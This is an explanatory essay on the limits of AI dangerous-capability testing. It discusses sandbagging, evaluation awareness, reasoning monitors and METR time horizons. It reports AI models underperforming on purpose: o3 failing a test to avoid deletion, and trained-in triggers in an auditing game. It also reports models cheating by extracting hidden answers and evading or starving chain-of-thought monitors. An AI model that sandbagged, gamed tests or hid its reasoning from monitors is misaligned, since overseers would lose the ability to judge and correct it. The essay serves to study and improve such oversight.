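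Repeated failures are stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test methods differ. Ten tests with the same token limit may all fail because of that limit, but further training, repeated attempts and larger token limits have different weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues tried several methods on gpt-oss, and its hacking scores barely moved. This was better evidence of a real limit on the model's ability than several hundred more problems in the original scaffold would have been. A flat score can still mislead, since the model may need a tool or a kind of training that nobody has tried. McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains in their own experiment may be due to their set-up.

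Wallace and colleagues list ways their own work may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, giving the model a browser or a terminal but not dividing the work between agents. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data, though a determined attacker might try to.

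How much this matters depends on who else has access to the model. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, outside users normally see the version that refuses dangerous requests, and the developer can monitor what they do. The developer's testers have much better access, so Barnett and Thiergart think the testers may be able to show that their elicitation was good enough to rule out misuse. Once a developer has released a model for download, an attacker has the same access as the testers and can wait years for better methods. Testers then have to estimate what people might achieve with techniques that don't exist yet, and the developer can't take the model back if the estimate is wrong.

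Google DeepMind's standard is that testers should put as much effort into elicitation as a motivated bad actor would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that how much this is remains an open question, since there will always be some way to improve a model's performance a little further. The standard is still useful because it gives testers a level of effort to match and a reason to state their budget.

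The cost of thorough elicitation varies greatly. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 security tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model, a trivial sum for a large developer. Retraining a model as OpenAI did may cost millions, and it takes skilled staff away from other work. Even building a good scaffold takes time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on scaffolds for two of the models whose time horizons it measured, and did less for the rest. A company about to release a new model may have enough money for thorough elicitation but not enough time.

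Testers can also use evidence from outside the tests. When METR concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk of automating AI research or acting on its own, it relied partly on the model's written reasoning and on what OpenAI told it about the model's training and elicitation. The agencies had done something similar in 1961, when their knowledge of a new missile gave them a reason to expect few launchers of the old type. Such evidence lowers p, so a failed test leaves less doubt even if the test is no better.

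### How late would testers notice?

A missed ability may show up when testers evaluate the next model, or the one after that. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. They place AI systems on a single scale of danger from 0 to 10, and systems move up it by one unit at each step of progress. Tests at each level have a detection rate, r. If the true level has reached y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests have not yet revealed anything at or above the threshold is:

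chance of missing the crossing = exp(−∫ r(u) du), from u = y* to u = y

If the rate is a constant k, the chance of missing the crossing is exp(−k(y − y*)). This chance shrinks as AI moves further past the threshold, because more of the tests then apply.

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and compare good tests with tests that have a quarter of the detection rate. Their results correspond to rates of about 2 and 0.5. On average, someone notices the crossing half a step late with the good tests and 1.5 steps late with the weaker ones. With the weaker tests, there is also a chance of about exp(−2.5), or 8%, that nobody has noticed by the time AI reaches the top of the scale.

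Bova and colleagues then suppose that testers have lacked the resources to build good tests for the most dangerous abilities, so that the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 10% with the good tests and 40% with the weaker ones. If the threshold lies well beyond the point where the good tests stop, the chance is over 80% in both cases. Putting all the effort into the most severe abilities does not solve the problem, because testers then get little warning as AI approaches the threshold. They recommend dividing the money between tests near the current level and tests for more serious dangers.

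The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured a detection rate for a real set of evaluations. The researchers assume that danger fits on one scale, that tests never give false alarms and that tests at each new level provide fresh information, but they say these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. A weakness shared by every test would break the last assumption and could make late detection more likely. If that weakness lowered the detection rate to 0.1 at every level, their formula would give a 61% chance of missing the crossing.

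AISI and the security company Irregular found that the usual token limits in computer security tests kept the strongest models from showing all they could do. Until late 2025, a larger limit rarely changed a result, because most models soon lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake. Models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allowed.

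## Can a model hide what it can do?

For four years Khrushchev claimed missiles that the Soviet Union did not have. Soviet secrecy protected the bluff by keeping out anyone who might have noticed that the launch sites were missing. A sandbagging model would mislead people in the opposite direction, by seeming weaker than it is. That can lead a developer to release the model without the safeguards, monitoring or access limits it needs, as O'Brien points out in *Evaluation Awareness*, whereas an exaggerated threat wastes money and raises tension. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closer precedent, because it was a real capability that its managers hid for years behind vaccine production.

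Models can also seem stronger than they are. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Testers can check for this kind of exaggeration by looking at how the model succeeded. Sandbagging is harder to detect because testers have only a failure to examine, and a deliberate mistake may look just like an honest one.

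Sandbagging differs from an innocent failure or an open refusal because the underperformance is strategic and depends on the context, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). A model may sandbag because someone instructed it to, because a developer trained it to, or because a low score serves some goal of its own. There is plenty of evidence that models can underperform when instructed or trained to, but much less that they choose to do so for their own goals.

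### Underperformance on instruction

The simplest way to study sandbagging is to tell a model to do badly and see whether anyone can detect it. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave three small models 2,000 questions with ten possible answers each. The instruction had little effect on two of the models, but it lowered the score of the third, Llama-3-8B, from 38% to 22%.

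The model followed the instruction crudely, choosing option E about half the time, even after Cacioli moved the answers to different positions. When E was correct, the model scored 72%, far above its honest average. A tester could spot this pattern from the answers alone. Cacioli warns that a more sophisticated model would not leave such a pattern, and that the check's false-alarm rate is unknown.

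Larger models are much better at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, describes a similar experiment with a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. When told to underperform, both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then used a second AI model as a monitor to read their reasoning (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and look for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor still caught nearly all the questions that Sol had got wrong on purpose, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of 50 programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

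OpenAI also tried the first layer of its ordinary monitoring system, which checks a model's actions as well as its reasoning. On the knowledge test, it caught almost no sandbagging by either model, even when OpenAI had not asked them to hide it. On the programming tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging when OpenAI had not asked Astra to hide it, and 2.1% when OpenAI had. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

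The change has been quick. Cacioli cites a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which leading models got past a monitor of their reasoning 16% to 36% of the time. The tests differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Astra's rate of nearly 90% on the knowledge test is still a large increase.

All these models were following instructions. The experiments show that a leading model can underperform without being detected, but not that it would do so for reasons of its own. They are more directly relevant to the risk of a dishonest developer. If outsiders test a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer could add a hidden instruction to underperform.

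### Underperformance trained in by a developer

A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests without needing an instruction to do so. The developer might even do this by accident. Training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only suppress it, and training meant to stop refusals may leave a model that no longer refuses but still does poor work.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people could detect models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, split into two teams. The first team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless a secret trigger was present, which let the team prove that the ability was still there. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of them odd habits to arouse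 suspicion. The second team was not told which models were which. It received the models and their scores on tasks in reasoning, programming, science, computer security and noughts and crosses, and had to say how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but not train the models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. A judgement counted as correct if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagging model, or at 50% or less for an honest one.

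| Model | What it was | Testers' probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on computer security tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

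In the first phase, the testers classified only Oak correctly, as sandbagging. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was also sandbagging. In the second phase, they correctly classified Cedar as sandbagging and Maple as honest but no longer caught Oak, so they got two of the five models right. They gave Oak and Maple the same probability of sandbagging, so they could not tell the two apart. Taylor and colleagues think the testers probably exaggerated some of their probabilities because the rules required at least 90% to count a model as caught.

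Cedar escaped detection in the first phase because its wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model. The testers read many of them and found nothing suspicious. Changing the prompts raised some honest models' scores more than it raised Cedar's. The testers also wrongly suspected Yew, a copy of the small model they were using as an honest reference, with extra parts that did nothing. They expected more from a model of its apparent size and mistook its weakness for concealment, just as Air Force officers had mistaken an absence of Soviet launch sites for concealment.

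The most promising method in the first phase was a probe, a simple program that looks for patterns associated with deception in a model's internal activity. It gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives also set it off in Baobab and Oak, and the testers did not rely on it.

#### One correct example

In the second phase, the testers repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single record of a stronger model solving a problem from the test. This restored Cedar's hidden performance in full. The testers ran out of time before they could try this on Oak for the computer security tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

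This was more than Oak had been hiding, since the secret trigger raised its score by only 13 points. The training had evidently helped the model in other ways. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on science questions, and the honest reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

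Such false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models sandbag, and that a check catches 90% of them but also flags 20% of honest models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 sandbaggers and 190 honest models, so a flagged model would have only a 19% chance of being a sandbagger.

Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train models on the task being tested, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. Developers do not need to know why a model's earlier score was low to find out what it can do. They still have good reason to find out whether it was sandbagging, since a model that deceives its testers may be dangerous in other ways.

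The method needs a correct example of the right kind of task. Training Cedar on most of the other tasks also restored its performance in computer security, but this did not work for Oak, which underperformed only in computer security. For open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write a correct example. Testers could instead reward the model for good attempts, but they would have nothing to reward if it always did badly. The model might also do well when it detected that it was in training and continue to underperform outside it.

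The game was also a limited trial. One team of testers examined ten models, including five easier ones in a practice round, so the results give no reliable detection rate. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same original model, and the tasks had clear right answers. In the practice round, the testers caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest ones.

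More importantly, the first team had trained the underperformance directly into Cedar and Oak, so neither model had to work out when or how to do it. A model that decided for itself might reveal this in its reasoning and so be easier to catch, but it might also resist attempts to restore its performance. Taylor and colleagues warn that their success with a single example may not carry over to such a model.

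### Underperformance that a model chooses

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. Nobody had told the model to preserve itself, but according to O'Brien it worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately gave enough wrong ones to fail.

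The researchers built this situation and supplied the motive. A real evaluation has no such note, but it may provide a similar motive. As Anthropic explains in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that shows it can contribute to weapons of mass destruction could trigger major new safeguards that limit its actions. Developers publish these policies, so a model could learn about them from its training data.

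Other evidence suggests that current models seldom behave this way without prompting. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for models that behave well only when they suspect oversight. They placed 13 freely available reasoning models in situations where they could misbehave, and none reliably showed this pattern. Some models declined to misbehave out of honesty, and others misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in a test. To continue the study, the researchers had to instruct or train models to hide their goals. Because the study looked for bad conduct rather than hidden ability, it is only indirect evidence about whether models hide what they can do.

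Anthropic has also looked for sandbagging by its models while its staff use them. It found none by Claude Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1, though its monitoring caught rare attempts to get around restrictions to finish a user's task. This is useful evidence about ordinary work, but a model that underperformed only on weapons tests would have little occasion to do so while writing Anthropic's software.

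Testers often use versions of a model without safety training to prevent refusals, but removing that training may also make the model less honest. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives rates of covert deception in 24 artificial settings. The finished GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.5% of cases and o3 in 5.1%, but the "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 did so in 28.4%. These rates cover many kinds of covert deception besides sandbagging.

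Asking a model whether it is sandbagging does not solve the problem, because models can confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested models with no known tendency to sandbag on 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B gave false confessions on three of them, including that its developers had trained it to imitate a weaker model on evaluations. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave false confessions on six.

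### Models that recognise a test

To underperform in tests but not elsewhere, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, clearly showed it. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic still considered the model safe but called the behaviour an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that the low rate of deception it found was partly due to the model's awareness of the test.

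Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its reasoning for remarks about being in a test. The OpenAI card for Astra gives several rates for such remarks.

| Setting | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) | 41.1% |
| The same tests, maximum reasoning effort | – | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9.6% |

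The simulation used real coding requests from OpenAI's staff and was fairly realistic. Another model, given a simulated record and the original, picked Astra's simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. Remarks about being tested appeared in 0.76% of the original records, which came from a mixture of models doing real work.

The rates in the table are probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified AISI's tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

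A model that recognises a test may still do its best, so high awareness of being tested is not evidence of sandbagging. It does, however, make good behaviour less reassuring. Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because its awareness of being tested was so high and testing lasted only three days.

More realistic scenarios help mainly with tests of conduct, in which the model's actions should appear to have real consequences. They help less with tests of ability, because few models would mistake a long series of virology questions for ordinary use, however carefully they were written. Testers of dangerous abilities mostly have to accept that the model will recognize the test, and look for signs that it is holding back.

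### Reading the reasoning

METR looked for such signs in 2025, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI reviewer read the model's reasoning and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The reviewer also found many cases of cheating, which showed that the model's reasoning could reveal behavior its developers did not want. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions also made METR more confident that neither the scores nor the monitoring results were misleading.

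In February 2026 Anthropic described a larger check on Claude Opus 4.6. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random from dangerous-capability evaluations of the finished model, two partly trained versions and a version without safety training. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched them for refusals, deliberate errors and unhelpful answers, and for any sign that Opus 4.6 had considered these. A researcher then reviewed the results for every transcript that Sonnet 4.5 marked as possible sandbagging or otherwise concerning. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

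Anthropic also considered that Opus 4.6 might underperform without writing anything about it. If this habit had developed partway through training, later versions of the model should have scored lower than earlier ones on some tasks. Out of about 200 tasks, Anthropic found eight with a clear drop:

- Two were tests of AI research on which even the lowest-scoring version did well.
- Three were weapons-related tasks that later versions refused to do. The version without safety training did not refuse and scored highly.
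- One was a computer security test. Anthropic was confident that the cause was a quirk that appeared only when the model had a short working memory.
- Two were weapons-related tasks with few refusals and no clear explanation. After a brief investigation, Anthropic thought the drops were probably harmless variation.

This is a sensible check. It would probably catch a model that sandbagged openly or suddenly started sandbagging, but it would miss one that had held back from the start, since its scores would never fall. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected", though it thinks a current model would be unlikely to sandbag this way consistently without sometimes mentioning it.

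METR's research supports that view for complicated behaviour. METR gave models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. When a model had to reason to use a clue, a monitor could almost always tell from its reasoning that it had used one. OpenAI found something similar when it asked Astra to secretly solve a hard maths problem while writing software. A monitor that could see both the model's reasoning and its actions always caught it.

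However, sandbagging may not need much reasoning. A model that already knows the answer to a multiple-choice question only has to pick a wrong one. Astra can also do far more than its predecessor without written reasoning. On maths problems solved this way, AISI measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes at a 50% success rate, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

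Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. OpenAI asked them to solve a problem while following odd rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In another test, OpenAI merely told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote less reasoning, and the monitor missed attacks that it had otherwise always caught.

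Claude shows a similar trend. In one set of tests, Anthropic gave models a harmful task to carry out secretly alongside an ordinary one. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6.

OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause this in Astra by directly rewarding or penalising what the model wrote in its reasoning, but it is still investigating the cause. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, told Transformer that monitoring of reasoning was central to its strategy and "has no good substitute now". O'Brien also worries that competition will push developers towards models that do not reason in words. He wants governments to set minimum standards for readable reasoning, similar to the START treaty's ban on encrypting most missile test signals.

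### Checks that do not depend on the reasoning

Anthropic has tried to make Claude Opus 4.6 less aware that it is being tested by changing its internal activity. Researchers compared the model's activity on text describing a test with its activity on text describing ordinary use, then weakened the patterns that distinguished the two while the model did other tasks. If the model had been holding back on biology questions because it recognised a test, its score should have risen. Anthropic found no evidence of sandbagging on the two sets of biology questions it tried.

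In simulated conversations that tested the model's conduct, weakening one of these patterns moderately increased misbehaviour. The method can therefore change how a model acts, so the biology result is more informative than if the method had never had any effect. Anthropic calls the investigation preliminary, and it does not use these questions to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

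Haroen and colleagues tried to change what a model, Kimi K2.6, believed about the test. They instructed it to pursue sales at the expense of honesty, but only when it was confident that nobody was watching. When given a memo stating that monitoring had failed, the model suspected a trap, so it withheld unwelcome facts from a customer in only 11% of cases. The researchers then trained it on invented documents that made the memo believable, and the rate rose to 90%.

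A similar approach might expose a model that hides an ability when it expects punishment for showing it. It would not need readable reasoning or a realistic test. But the training often damaged the models' reasoning, and the researchers had to add a step to limit the damage. They also say that a model that shows no change could still be hiding something.

Training on the task still has the best record of revealing hidden abilities, with the limits that Taylor and colleagues describe. OpenAI included such training when it tried to get the most out of gpt-oss, so its attempt probably guarded against sandbagging as well as poor elicitation. A tester can use several of these methods on the same model, which would have to defeat all of them to keep an ability hidden. That would be harder than deceiving a monitor that only reads its reasoning, but nobody has run a blind trial against a model that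 chose to sandbag.

Better behaviour will make the problem harder in one respect. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. This somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. A later model with a much cleaner record might be more honest, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders cannot tell which by testing the model before release; they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

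## Do test results stay true long enough to be useful?

A photograph of a Soviet launch complex stayed useful for months, because a complex took at least 18 months to build. AI developers replace their models much faster. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after it released Claude Opus 5.5. At that pace, it would bring out eleven models in 18 months.

A test result showing that a model can do something stays true longer than a photograph, because a trained model is a fixed file. If it can break into a particular computer today, the same file will still be able to do so in ten years. A failure is less lasting, because someone may find better tools for the same model, as Google's researchers did with GPT-4 Turbo. Officials also rarely need to know about one model alone, since they have to make rules for models that nobody has trained yet.

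The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025 as an annual survey of what AI could do. By October, its team had decided that once a year was not enough. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

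Tests also go out of date when models get too good for them. This happened in the spring of 2026 to METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of what AI can do without help.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary tests have no common scale. Humanity's Last Exam is harder than the older tests it was meant to replace, but nobody can say how much harder. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* proposed using the time people take to complete a task as the scale.

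METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security whose results a program can check. It hires people skilled in the field, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts do not distort much, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. The model attempts each task six times, up to a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR checks that the model had enough tokens.

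METR now has a success rate and a human time for each task. Success generally falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line, to describe the fall. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, meaning the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

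METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two estimates are enough to work out the rest of the curve, with b at about 0.58.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
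| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

The curve is shallow, so doubling the length of a task lowers the odds of success by only a third. A modest improvement therefore lengthens the horizon a lot. For example, a model with 50% higher odds of success on every task would have twice the horizon.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. Thomas Kwa's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a computer screen. Claude Sonnet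 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A long horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence of how much a model could help someone in a virology laboratory.

Nathan Witkin thinks the measure is close to worthless. In *Against the METR graph*, he objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a program grades them, they involve no other people or AI systems, and mistakes seldom have consequences. He also calls the sample of people used to measure how long the tasks take humans very small and biased. METR has published evidence for the first complaint. Software maintainers to whom it showed AI-written code that had passed automated tests would have rejected about half of it. But a measure with unrealistic tasks can still show whether one model is better than another if it has enough tasks that the better model cannot do.

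### When the tasks ran out

Most tasks behind the original measure took people 8 hours or less. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take about 15 months.

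The range was so wide because METR needs failures as well as successes to place the curve. When a model fails most tasks above a certain length, those failures show where the curve crosses 50%. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, so there were very few clear failures.

With so little data at the top, the choice of statistical method also matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* had already described a similar weakness in the 2025 results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because the model's failure on every task between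 two and four hours pulled the whole curve down.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours (range 8.5 to 55 hours). It also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, a little over three months after it had enlarged the task set.

Some commentators took this to mean that nobody could measure the limits of AI any more. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR had run out of tasks only for the 50% reading. It still had plenty of hard enough tasks for the 80% reading, and even more for the 95% reading. Those higher readings matter to an employer, who needs reliable work, but a hacker who can keep trying may be satisfied with a model that succeeds half the time or much less. For that kind of danger, the 50% reading is more relevant, and METR could no longer measure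 it well.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title goes on to say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives The Information's account of the main result, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had chosen working time as its scale because it could measure it with a clock, but the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

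### A survey of 16 staff

Saturation was also a problem for Anthropic in February 2026, when it argued in a Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its staff.

METR reviewed this part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the small sample, Anthropic's framing of the survey and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. The argument dealt with full automation of research, but AI could speed research up a great deal before reaching that point.

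The small sample is a serious problem even if it was picked at random. If 16 randomly picked people all say no to a question, as many as one in six of their colleagues might still say yes, and those could be the ones who have learned how to get the most from the model.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By the time of the review, METR's own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. Roland Inlow made a similar argument in 1960 about the traces that a large missile programme would leave. This argument works for a model that many people already use, but a developer cannot rely on it when deciding whether to release a model, because nobody outside the company has yet had the chance to find anything.

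The survey resembles estimates of Soviet missiles made before the satellites, when Thomas Lanphier of Convair judged the Soviet test programme by his experience with American missiles. Unlike Lanphier, Anthropic's staff had worked with what they were judging. METR had learned from an experiment with programmers that such experience helps, but less than one might expect.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

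In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR found that they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

The slowdown finding soon went out of date because it concerned the tools of early 2025. The programmers' mistake is of more lasting interest. They had just done the work and were judging something simple, yet they were wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered them. It is much harder to judge whether a model could replace a researcher.

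METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but reported in February that problems with the new trial made its results hard to interpret (METR, 2026). Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. These were likely to be the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial probably understated AI's effect. METR thought that AI was by then speeding programmers up, but could not say by how much. Randomised trials of this kind become harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer people are willing to work without them.

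Later in the year METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the effect is that large. The effect is hard to measure partly because people take on different work when they have AI. A programmer may use it to build a small tool that would never have been worth a week of effort, and it is unclear whether to count that as a week saved.

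In a pilot it described on 30 November, METR got round the shortage of volunteers by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program for training a model. This design can measure how much more useful one model is than another, but not how much either helps compared with no AI, so it would be of limited use for deciding whether a model had crossed a fixed threshold.

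Developers continue to survey their staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, reports what researchers said they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its people. Asking this is better than asking for an estimate of time saved, because people have to weigh AI against something they value. But the trade is hypothetical, and the programmers in METR's trial would presumably have given something up to keep their tools too.

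### Projecting the trend

If a test result goes out of date, forecasters can extrapolate from the trend in earlier results. METR found in 2025 that the time horizon of AI models (the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people) had doubled about every seven months over six years. An official could use this unusually steady trend to plan for next year's models without having tested them.

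The official would have planned for too little capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached six or seven hours by September 2026, when OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra. On METR's new tasks, such models had a horizon of about a working week. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is far too large for the tasks alone to explain. A doubling every four months, the pace that METR's later results suggested, would have given about 26 hours. Horizons kept growing exponentially, as forecast, but faster than the forecast rate.

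Wohlstetter showed that American forecasts of Soviet missiles had a similar fault, except where they covered launchers already under construction. The closest AI equivalent of a launcher under construction is a model that a developer has trained but not yet released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the cycle in which AI helps to build better AI.) Adding Anthropic's internal models to the graph made the acceleration clear. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these trends closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, but METR's November assessment of Anthropic put the pace at roughly double.

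Equal steps on the time scale may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models may have moved through the easier range quickly, making the trend there look steeper than it was. But the growth from one hour to a week happened above that range, so this cannot explain why the seven-month forecast was too low.

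#### The gap between tests and real work

An accurate forecast of test results can also mislead people about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used the 80% success rate to compare projections based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google have published about tasks their own staff gave to AI.

| | Length at 80% success in real work | How many times longer the projection was |
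|---|---|---|
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 |
| OpenAI, adjusted by Naam | about 16 minutes | 33 |

The projections are therefore between six and nine hours. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools, so he was not trying to maximize the gap. Part of the gap comes from METR's choice of people, who were new to the task. Somebody who knows the code may work up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four, which probably reflects the messiness of real work.

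Naam also finds that the gap has been growing, but agents have improved at real work too. At OpenAI, their estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

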